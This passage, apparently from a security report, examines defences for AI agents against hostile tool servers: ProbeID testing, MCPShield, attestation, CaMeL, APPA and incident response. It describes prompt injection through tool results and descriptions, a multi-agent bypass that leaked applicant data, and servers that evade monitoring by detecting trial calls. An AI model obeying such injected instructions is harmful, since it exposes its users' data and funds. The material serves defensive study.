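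### How many test inputs does it take?

Chen and colleagues prove that ProbeID picks a correct tool with probability at least 1 − δ if

m > (2/γ²) · ln(2K/δ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- **m** is the number of test inputs, each of which goes to every candidate.
- **K** is the number of candidate tools, including the genuine one.
- **γ** (gamma) is the margin. Every wrong candidate's average difference from the stored answers must exceed the genuine tool's by at least this much.
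- **δ** (delta) is the highest acceptable probability of failure.
- **ln** is the natural logarithm.

With γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the factor 2/γ² is 8. For nine candidates, 8 · ln(360) is about 47.1, so ProbeID needs 48 inputs. For 90 candidates, 8 · ln(3,600) is about 65.5, so it needs 66. Ten times as many candidates require only 18 more inputs, but the total number of calls rises from 432 to 5,940 because every candidate must answer every input.

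The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For one candidate, the probability that an average of m independent scores between 0 and 1 differs from its true value by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2mε²). The probability that this happens for at least one of K candidates is therefore at most 2Ke^(−2mε²). If every average is within γ/2 of its true value, the genuine tool still has the lowest average score. Setting ε to γ/2 and the limit for K candidates to δ gives the formula.

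The bookkeeper's client has only one candidate, the server at billing.example, and must decide whether to keep using it. The same formula with K = 1 gives the number of inputs ProbeID needs to refuse a hostile replacement with 95% probability. The table applies this formula to the four-field invoice.

| Invoices with a false bank account | Inputs needed if any difference scores 1 | Inputs needed with partial credit |
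|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 119 |
| One in ten | 738 | 11,805 |
| One in a hundred | 73,778 | 1,180,442 |

These are worst-case figures that allow for tools whose answers vary. If a tool always gives the same answer to the same input, the client can refuse it after one changed answer. The client then needs only 299 inputs for a 95% chance of catching a server that falsifies one invoice in a hundred.

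The guarantee assumes that the stored answers are trustworthy and that, when ProbeID chooses among several candidates, the genuine tool is one of them. It also assumes that ProbeID draws its inputs at random, that one call does not affect the answer to the next, and that the operator decides which inputs to answer falsely without knowing which ones ProbeID will draw.

The margin is harder to establish, because it depends on what the attacker changes and on whether the test inputs reveal the change. A client can't know γ in advance. In practice, the client decides how many tests it can run, and the formula gives the smallest change it can reliably detect.

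### What ProbeID caught and missed

Chen and colleagues first tested ProbeID on recorded answers from a public collection of tools. They mixed each genuine tool with up to eight copies that had the same description but gave altered answers, and allowed at most 12 test inputs. With eight copies, ProbeID picked the genuine tool in 95.6% of cases. Programs that chose by description did so in about 11%, no better than chance among nine candidates.

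A plain check for identical answers did equally well on such clean recordings, so the success came from comparing answers rather than from ProbeID's scoring method. The experiment also provides little evidence about the bound, because the inputs were not random and ProbeID had to choose a tool every time. With thresholds based on the theory, it would have decided only 15.3% of the eight-copy cases, all correctly, and abstained on the rest.

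In a second experiment, an agent carried out 16 tasks using four servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. The researchers replaced each server with a version that had the same name and definitions but gave some wrong answers. To find those answers, they also sent the agent's calls to the original servers.

ProbeID reduced the number of tasks in which the agent received wrong values from 15 to 9, out of 16. It refused no genuine servers in 269 checks. The benchmark's scoring rated every task as successful, with or without wrong values, so an owner who checked only whether the agent finished its work would not have noticed them.

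To provide this protection, ProbeID sent up to 512 inputs per check. It made 126,428 test calls in total, while the agent made 1,323 calls of its own. The stricter rule, which counts any difference as 1, did about as well with 32 inputs per check. It made 8,412 test calls and left wrong values in 8 tasks, though the researchers ran that version only once.

In the main run, all the wrong values that got past ProbeID came from two tools. One calculates the determinant of a matrix the user has stored under a name. ProbeID's generator made up names that nobody had stored, so the genuine and hostile versions both replied that no such matrix existed. The other converts a batch of measurements and takes a complicated nested list as input. The generator could produce only seven different inputs for it, and none used a conversion that the hostile version falsified.

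Both hostile tools scored exactly 0, so they would have passed however often ProbeID repeated its tests. A hostile version of `get_invoice` could also go undetected. Its schema specifies only that it takes an invoice number, and an honest server and a hostile one would both answer "not found" to an invented number. The bookkeeper would have to supply real invoice numbers for the test to distinguish between them.

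A client can also miss small changes that its test inputs do reach. Chen and colleagues tested 38 read-only tools with attacks they had chosen before drawing the test inputs. When a locally run tool gave a false answer to one input in twenty, ProbeID accepted it in 14 of 22 cases, even after hundreds of tests. A more sensitive rule, which the researchers added after seeing these results, caught all 14. But it also refused every legitimate update that changed an answer, including harmless ones that added a field.

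### Seven changed tools over eleven weeks

In the same researchers' eleven-week study of real servers, 7 of 59 tools changed their answers while their version numbers stayed the same, and such a client would have to interpret these changes. Three of the seven were weather tools, whose answers are supposed to change. Another three worded their error messages differently after a reinstall, apparently because a library they depended on had changed version.

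The seventh tool recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation. Its score rose from 0.10 after one day to 1.00 by day 55, while two other tools on the same server did not change. Chen and colleagues traced the rise to the online service the tool queries but did not identify a cause.

A change on the client's side can also look like drift. The researchers renamed a folder on their own machine, which changed a file server's list of permitted folders. They did not count this case among the seven.

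ProbeID refused four of the 59 tools when it applied the stricter rule to the final answers, using at most 32 inputs. Three were among the seven that had changed, and the fourth refusal was a measurement error. ProbeID accepted the other four changed tools, three of which had only one stored input. A single input cannot meet the statistical threshold for refusal, even if the answer is completely different.

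### MCPShield and its periodic check

MCPShield, published in February 2026, uses a language model to judge, at three stages, whether a server's behaviour fits the description of its tools. It doesn't need a set of known answers.

Before the first real use of a server, MCPShield has the model write trial calls with invented data, four per tool by default, and judge the results. It rejects the server if more than half of the results look malicious or inconsistent with the tool's description. During use, MCPShield runs the server in a sandbox that blocks forbidden actions and records the files the server opens, the programs it starts and the internet addresses it contacts.

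MCPShield then checks periodically for drift. It keeps a summary of the first five calls as a baseline. Every three calls after that, the model compares recent calls with the baseline and scores the drift from 1 to 5, with a rejection threshold of 4. MCPShield instructs the model not to treat a change alone as malicious, and to give a high score only if the server's behaviour conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects, such as reading a sensitive file.

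*MCPShield* reports tests with 16 servers that switched to malicious tools partway through a run of up to 15 calls. Every attack succeeded against the undefended agents. MCPShield stopped between 78.5% and 97.5% of them on average, depending on which of six models it used.

The drift check accounts for only a small part of that success. Averaged across the models, the trial calls caught about 25% of the attacks, the sandbox 47% and the drift check 18%. The trial calls' share is surprising, since the servers were supposed to be harmless at first. The trial calls may have counted towards the number of calls that triggered the switch.

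The sandbox works only for a server on the user's own machine. *MCPShield* studies that case and names support for remote servers as future work. The sandbox could not record what billing.example does, so the drift check could compare only the server's tool definitions and answers.

The schedule leaves gaps too. With the settings used in the tests, the drift check runs after calls 8, 11 and 14. A server that turned hostile on call 9 could return three false invoices before the next check. If it turned hostile on call 5, its hostile behaviour would become part of the baseline.

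MCPShield also labels its trial calls as trials, so a hostile server can behave well when it detects the label. One of the malicious servers in the tests partly did this, making hidden changes to files and contacting outside addresses only during real calls.

False alarms varied widely between models. MCPShield rejected an average of 2.4% of harmless servers with GPT-4o-mini, but 29.4% with Qwen3-235B. *MCPShield* describes these rates as low, which is hard to accept for Qwen3-235B.

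### Tools whose answers vary

Testing against stored answers works best when the correct answer never changes. In the study of real servers, Chen and colleagues sent each tool the same inputs three times at the start, and 16 of the 59 tools gave varying answers. ProbeID measures this normal variation when a tool is approved and raises its threshold to allow for it. On the most variable weather tool in the test of 38, the allowance was so large that ProbeID accepted a replacement that falsified every answer.

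Ignoring the parts that vary also means missing changes to them. ProbeID discards twelve kinds of field by name, including `date` and `id`. If billing.example stored the payment deadline in a field called `date`, the operator could change it on every invoice without affecting the score.

A client can avoid much of the variation by asking for data that should no longer change, such as last year's temperatures or January's invoices. But an attacker has little reason to falsify an invoice that the firm has already paid. If the operator of billing.example changes the bank account only on new invoices, every stored answer will still match.

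To catch a false account number, the bookkeeper has to compare some new invoices with copies obtained directly from the suppliers. SHIELD, the defence that learns a server's normal range of answers, accepts more variation than ProbeID, but it could still miss a false account number because it can look as normal as a real one.

### Tools that are unsafe to test

A client can't safely test a payment tool by making a payment, or a deletion tool by deleting a file. Even a harmless call can spoil later tests by changing the server's state. Chen and colleagues built a counter that added 1 to a running total with each call, and a hostile version that added 2. When all the tests used the same running server, the genuine counter no longer matched its own stored answers because earlier tests had raised the total, and ProbeID abstained in all 30 trials. When each set of tests started with a fresh copy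 of the server, ProbeID identified the genuine counter every time.

The researchers therefore recommend testing such tools in a copy that can be reset, or through a dry-run mode that takes no real action. The user can make the copy if the server is installed, but only the operator can provide one for a remote server, and the operator will know that every call to the copy is a test.

In their study of real servers, Chen and colleagues called only tools on a list of read-only ones. An ordinary client may have only the operator's own label for judging which tools are safe. MCPShield sends trial calls with invented data to servers that can transfer money, and an honest server that doesn't recognise the trial label might try to carry out the request.

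Tests that only read data can still be slow or expensive. A full check of a tool that queried a public weather service took about four minutes. A service that charges for each call would also charge for the tests.

### What testing from outside cannot see

If billing.example copies the firm's ledger and still returns the correct invoice, ProbeID's score is 0 however many tests the client runs.

Testing from one account also can't detect behaviour that the operator reserves for other customers. Even from the bookkeeper's own account, hundreds of tests are hard to disguise as ordinary use, because a sudden burst of requests for old invoices would stand out.

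The test inputs are also hard to keep secret for long. ProbeID draws them from the same stored set each time, and in the experiment with the agent it used the whole set at every check. An operator who watches the requests can learn the set, answer those inputs honestly and give false answers to all others. Chen and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover this.

Testing can miss behaviour that depends on a value the tester is very unlikely to guess. In one test, a tool was supposed to reveal a secret only to someone with a valid token. ProbeID caught a hostile version that accepted any token, but it would not have caught one that accepted a single extra token known only to the attacker.

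If the server is already hostile at approval, ProbeID stores false answers as the correct ones. It will then accept the false bank accounts as long as they stay the same. If somebody later repairs the server, ProbeID may refuse the corrected version. The client can reduce this risk by checking the first answers against another source, such as the suppliers' invoices.

### Remote attestation

A client could ask for evidence of which code a server is running instead of inferring it from the server's answers. Remote attestation provides this evidence using the server's hardware. The operator runs the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of the processor. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), even the machine's operating system cannot read or change what is inside.

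The client can then check the program as follows:

1. When the program starts, the hardware computes a hash of its code and initial configuration. This hash is the program's measurement.
2. The client sends the server a new random number.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and the random number. Its signing key traces back to the chip's manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the random number prevents the server from reusing an old report.
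4. The report also contains the key for the encrypted connection, which proves that the client is talking to this program and not to another machine that has forwarded the report.
5. The client checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects. Only then does it send its token.

The client has to get the expected value from somebody it trusts. *TrustMee* (2026) describes an internet standards framework in which a separate party, the reference value provider, supplies it. If billing.example supplied the value itself, it could publish hostile code along with the matching measurement.

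Publishing the source code solves much of this problem if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same program. A researcher could read the code for `get_invoice`, build it and publish the measurement. The bookkeeper's client could then confirm that the remote server was running that code.

The bookkeeper would regain some of the advantages of an installed package, because her client could refuse a connection as soon as the code changed and a researcher could compare the June code with the March code. The operator could still treat some customers differently, but only through a rule in the published code or data from outside it. Unlike the user of a package, she could not keep the March version running after the operator replaced it.

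Unless operators publish their code, a new measurement shows only that something has changed. Honest operators update their code often, so the client would get too many alerts, as with definition hashes, and the bookkeeper would have no new text to review.

### What attestation leaves open

Attestation proves which code is running but not that the code is harmless. Someone still has to review the code, and they can miss a backdoor.

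Attestation also doesn't verify data outside the protected program. If an intruder changes a supplier's bank account in the database behind billing.example, the approved code will return the false number. A program that loads its rules from elsewhere after starting can also change its behaviour while its measurement stays the same.

The accounting token is another weakness. If the operator keeps a copy outside the TEE, the operator can download the firm's ledger with a second program that the client never contacts. To prevent this, the token would have to exist only inside the TEE, and the published code would have to show that it never leaves.

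*The Proxy Knows Too Much* notes that attackers can also sometimes extract secrets from a TEE by physical means or by observing side effects of the processor's work. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, points out that proving which software is running does not prove who physically controls the machine. It says that somebody built hardware in 2025 to exploit such weaknesses. This matters for tool servers because a hostile operator may own the machine. Renting it from a large cloud company makes physical tampering harder for the operator, but customers must then trust that company too.

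### Does any tool server offer it?

A few experimental servers provide attestation evidence. Archestra's catalogue of MCP servers lists attestable-mcp-server, which runs in an Intel TEE. It sends the evidence while the encrypted connection is being set up, and users can rebuild the program from its public code to check the measurement. An April 2025 record in Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, shows that developers created the project on 27 March 2025 and last changed it the next day. A second project, trusted-mcp-server, was designed for Amazon's version of the technology. Its Ecosyste.ms record, also from April 2025, shows less than six minutes between its creation and its latest change. Either project may have developed since then, but neither record suggests a service with many users.

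A product can also use attested hardware without attesting the tool. PyPI's *Hardware-attested MCP runtime* describes cMCP, which runs a policy engine in a TEE between the agent and its tools. cMCP can prove to an outsider which rules the engine applied to the agent's calls. The tool is outside the TEE, so an operator could change the code behind `get_invoice` without invalidating cMCP's evidence.

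Wider use would require servers and clients to agree on how to exchange the evidence. Metere proposes a fixed web address where each server would publish an attestation document, but wrote in May 2026 that public MCP servers do not publish such documents. A client that required one would therefore reject practically every public server.

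## What limits the damage when a change goes unnoticed?

No client can see everything an operator does, so a firm has to plan for a change that gets past every check. Suppose billing.example turned hostile in June, but its definitions still match their hashes and its answers to test invoices are still correct. The operator can use the accounting token it already holds and put text and figures into the model's context. Through the model, it may also reach other tools, such as the mailbox and the tool that prepares bank transfers.

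The firm can limit the damage without knowing what the attack will look like. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that an agent without write access cannot delete protected data, whatever instructions it receives.

### Narrow permissions for each server

The accounting token lets billing.example read the whole accounting system, but `get_invoice` needs only invoices. If the token covered only this year's invoices, the hostile code could copy those but not the ledger. The accounting system has to enforce the limit, because a hostile operator can ignore any setting on its own server.

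ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, recommends giving agents only the permissions their approved tasks require. Some services make this difficult. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes how users of GitHub's MCP server grant it blanket access to their repositories, which could let a compromised tool copy private code into a public repository. Errico and colleagues counted more than 90 tools on that server, including one that deletes files. They also criticise a server from the data company Snowflake that accepts any database query. They would replace it with tools such as `get_revenue_for_month`, which runs a query the firm's data team has reviewed.

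The Model Context Protocol (MCP) limits what a server's operator can do with the token a client sends it. Servers must accept only tokens issued for their own use, so billing.example can't use the bookkeeper's token at the mailbox server, provided the mailbox server follows the rule.

Permissions also limit what a misled model can do. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests this with software that inserts the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate tool call, as if the model had obeyed. Assuming obedience is reasonable because each of the 13 frontier models in a competition the paper cites obeyed injected instructions in 0.5% to 8.5% of attacks. The permission checks lowered utility by 8.6 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

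Narrow permissions do nothing about a false bank account, because returning the account number is part of the server's job.

### Separate contexts

One server's text can steer the model's use of another server's tools, as in the WhatsApp demonstration. Shen and colleagues note that MCP does not isolate servers from each other by default, so the host has to isolate them.

The simplest way to limit the damage is to give each task its own agent with few tools. Errico and colleagues use the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for when an agent can read private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. An attacker who controls the untrusted content can steal the data. A remote tool server creates two of these conditions by itself, because its results are untrusted and the arguments of every call leave the firm. The bookkeeper's agent therefore meets all three as soon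 as it can also read the mailbox, even if it can't send email.

Some tasks need both servers. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) lets the main agent start a temporary copy of itself, called a child, to read untrusted material. Before the child starts, the main agent fixes the form of the child's answer, which can contain numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list, but no free text. The software then discards everything the child read.

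For an invoice, the child could return the amount, due date and account number in a fixed format. An instruction to search the mailbox would not fit any of those fields. But the child inherits the main agent's earlier context, so the host must also deny it the mailbox tool and any calls that would send private data out. A false account number would still fit the format, and Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a misled child can return such a value.

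### Rules on which data may enter which call

CaMeL, a 2025 design, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a program that specifies which tools to call and in what order.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the tools' results in variables that the planning model never reads.
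3. If a step requires understanding text, such as finding a due date in a letter, a second model does it. This model has no privileged tools, so an instruction in the letter can't make it send or delete anything.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and can refuse a call that breaks a rule.

Suppose the bookkeeper asks for a transfer to pay one invoice. The program calls `get_invoice` and passes the amount and account to the transfer tool. If the invoice ends with a request for recent emails, the request has no effect because the program contains no mailbox search. A rule can also forbid any call that would send mailbox data to billing.example.

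A false result can still affect which part of the program runs. If the program pays overdue invoices today and schedules the others, a false due date can make it pay an invoice early.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses it. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

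Multi-CaMeL extends CaMeL by sending instructions and data between agents separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The researchers tested it with five models on 949 attack cases per model. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

The average combines very different results for individual models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect weak attacks in the benchmark rather than immunity.

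CaMeL treats tool descriptions as trusted, so a changed tool definition could bypass its protections. If billing.example added a request for emails to the description of `get_invoice`, the planning model would read it and might include a mailbox search in the program. The benchmark did not test this case, because its attacks were in tool results and it used no rules about data. A firm that uses CaMeL with remote servers should also pin the servers' tool definitions.

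### The cost in completed tasks

On a separate benchmark of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the combined loss was about 14 points. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any data. The agent then had to follow that program, even when an unexpected result might have led an ordinary agent to try another tool.

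*SPA* (2026) also has the agent plan before it reads anything, and it completed fewer tasks mainly because of its data rules. The rules prevented the four attacks that had succeeded in 949 runs, but the share of completed tasks fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. About 53% of runs stopped at a rule check, typically because the plan used an untrusted tool result as an argument to a more sensitive tool.

When APPA blocks a call, it tries to reduce this drawback by offering the agent another way to proceed. It labels the agent's context with who may see its data and how far the data can be trusted. Reading something private or untrusted makes the label stricter, and nothing the agent reads later can relax it. In a simpler system, an agent that has read one untrusted web page may be unable to do anything sensitive for the rest of the session. With APPA, the agent can have a child agent read the page, or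 ask an authorised person or program to approve one exact call.

In the tests, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of office tasks with both options available, 56.5% without child contexts, and 35.0% without suggested ways to proceed.

| Design and test | Attack success without the rules | Attack success with them | Effect on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CaMeL (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 12.9% | 0.0% | About 25 points lower, on a separate benchmark |
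| *SPA* | 0.4% | 0% | From 53.0% to 29.0% |
| APPA, office tasks (Kravchenko and colleagues) | 30.0–39.5% | 0% | From 90.0–92.5% to 88.0–90.0% |

The rows can't be used to rank the designs, because the models, tasks and rules differed. APPA's small loss was measured on 20 office scenarios that the researchers ran repeatedly. On a second benchmark, APPA also stopped every attack, but agents completed only 64.2% to 76.7% of the tasks. The APPA paper's corresponding author works at Archestra, which runs a catalogue of MCP servers.

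*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that assigning sensitive tool calls to specific agents can also reduce the loss. For example, the bookkeeper's firm could let only one agent prepare transfers, and the rules could then restrict the other agents less.

None of these designs can detect a false bank account number. Multi-CaMeL, as tested, would pass it to the transfer tool, as the program specified. A strict rule like those in *SPA* would block the transfer, but it would also block every legitimate payment whose account number came from billing.example.

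### Confirmation and independent sources

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions for a safe action. The agent must pursue an authorised goal, the action must serve that goal, any instructions must come from an authorised source, and data must go only where it is permitted to go. A supplier payment sent to a false account fails the second condition, but it appears to meet all four to anyone who doesn't know the supplier's real account.

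Asking the bookkeeper to confirm the transfer helps only if the prompt gives her a way to judge it. A prompt with the supplier's name, the amount and an unfamiliar account number will look correct. A better prompt would show that the account differs from the one the firm paid in May and that the new number came from billing.example.

ASD (2026) recommends that a person review and approve agents' actions, particularly when third-party services are involved. To avoid consent fatigue, the firm should reserve approval prompts for actions that are hard to undo. Each approval should cover only the exact call the bookkeeper saw. APPA ties each approval to the full text of one call, so a misled agent can't reuse it for a different account.

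For important facts, the firm needs a source that billing.example cannot change. It could keep its own list of suppliers' accounts and pay only those. When an invoice shows a new account, somebody would call the supplier on a number the firm already had, because whoever changed the account could also have changed the phone number on the invoice. Checking against a second tool server would not help if both servers read the same database.

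This requires a phone call whenever a supplier really does change banks. Most facts an agent looks up don't justify that much work, so the firm can check an occasional sample of those instead.

### Gateways, self-hosted copies and direct connections

A firm can let each employee's client connect directly to billing.example, send all connections through a gateway, or run its own copy of the server. A gateway is a program between the clients and the servers that can block calls, filter data and keep logs.

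| Arrangement | Who controls updates? | What can fail for everyone at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | The operator | The operator's server |
| Gateway to a remote server | The operator controls the code; the firm can hold back new definitions and tools | The operator's server or the gateway |
| Self-hosted copy | The firm | The firm's own server and the people who maintain it |

If employees connect directly to billing.example, the firm may not know who uses it and cannot disconnect them all at once. A gateway makes that possible, and it can also stop the model from calling a newly added tool. Errico and colleagues recommend that when the gateway blocks a tool, it tell the agent that the tool is unavailable and notify an administrator.

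But the gateway sees all the traffic and may hold the tokens for every server behind it. An intruder who takes it over can alter any result and act as any employee. If another company runs the gateway, that company can also change its service after the firm has approved it. Errico and colleagues warn that attackers may target the monitoring system itself and recommend logs that reveal tampering.

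A gateway alone can run APPA's checks before and after each call, but keeping contexts separate requires control over the agent application or its traffic to the model.

The NSA advises organisations to run MCP servers locally when possible. Errico and colleagues propose a private registry that lists only reviewed servers with fixed versions and requires a new review before each update. They write that this prevents rug pulls, but the claim holds only for code an organisation runs itself.

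A firm that hosts its own copy of a server must install security fixes itself, or the copy will become outdated, like the retired servers that agents still install. Self-hosting also doesn't protect against false results if the copy only forwards requests to the operator's online service.

### After somebody finds the change

Suppose a supplier calls in August to ask why the firm hasn't paid. The firm should first stop pending payments, ask its bank to recall the false ones, and save its logs and copies of the tool definitions. It can then work through these steps:

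1. **Disconnect the server.** The firm blocks it at the gateway or removes it from every client, including scheduled agents that run without a user.
2. **Revoke the tokens.** Disconnecting does not take the accounting token away from billing.example, so the firm has to cancel it in the accounting system. It should also replace any passwords or keys that the agent may have sent to the server.
3. **Review past calls.** The firm looks for the earliest false result and lists what its agents sent. If it can't establish when the change began, it has to go back to the approval in March.
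4. **Correct the decisions.** It compares every affected invoice with the supplier's own copy and corrects payments, tax records and forecasts that relied on false figures.

The second step can take a long time if all employees share one token, because the firm has to update everyone's settings. A shared token also makes every call appear under the same identity in the logs, according to Errico and colleagues. The NSA notes that MCP does not require tokens to expire or specify how to revoke them. Binding tokens to the sender helps against an impostor who copies one, but not against an operator that misuses the access the firm gave it.

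The review depends on records the firm began keeping before the attack. Errico and colleagues recommend logging the user, time, session, original request, tool, arguments, server and full response, with secrets and personal data removed. With such a log, the bookkeeper can list every account number that billing.example has returned since March. The NSA reports that many MCP implementations keep no logs or only minimal ones.

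False data and instructions can also survive outside the server, because agents may have saved them in long-term memory, shared documents or notes for other agents. Matsuoka warns that removing the message that triggered an attack does not remove instructions already stored in memory. He also recommends that the compromised system's access rights not extend to recovery. At the bookkeeper's firm, this means the affected agent should not run the clean-up or be able to alter the backups.

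### What only the operator can disclose

The firm's logs show what the firm sent and received. Only the operator has the history of the server's code, the records of who logged in to change it and the list of other affected customers. The operator may be the only one who knows whether an intruder broke in or where the stolen data went. A hostile operator can destroy or falsify this evidence. The accounting system's provider may have independent logs of what data was read with the token, so the firm should request them early.

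Official guidance gives customers little power to demand the rest. NSA addresses its recommendations to organisations that adopt MCP. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which several agencies wrote together, also addresses organisations that develop and operate agents, but it is not binding.

Data protection law can require a server's operator to disclose a breach. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes personal data for a customer must notify the customer of a breach without undue delay. The customer then generally has 72 hours to inform the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The regulation also requires a contract that obliges the company to assist the customer and allow audits. But the regulation protects information about people, so it may not cover a falsified account number that belongs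 to a company. It also doesn't require operators to announce ordinary changes to their tools.

A contract can fill these gaps. The bookkeeper's firm could require billing.example to give notice before it changes a tool's definition or sells the business, report break-ins within a fixed time, and keep logs long enough for an investigation. An employee who connected the server by pasting its URL may have agreed only to the operator's standard terms, which may include none of these requirements.
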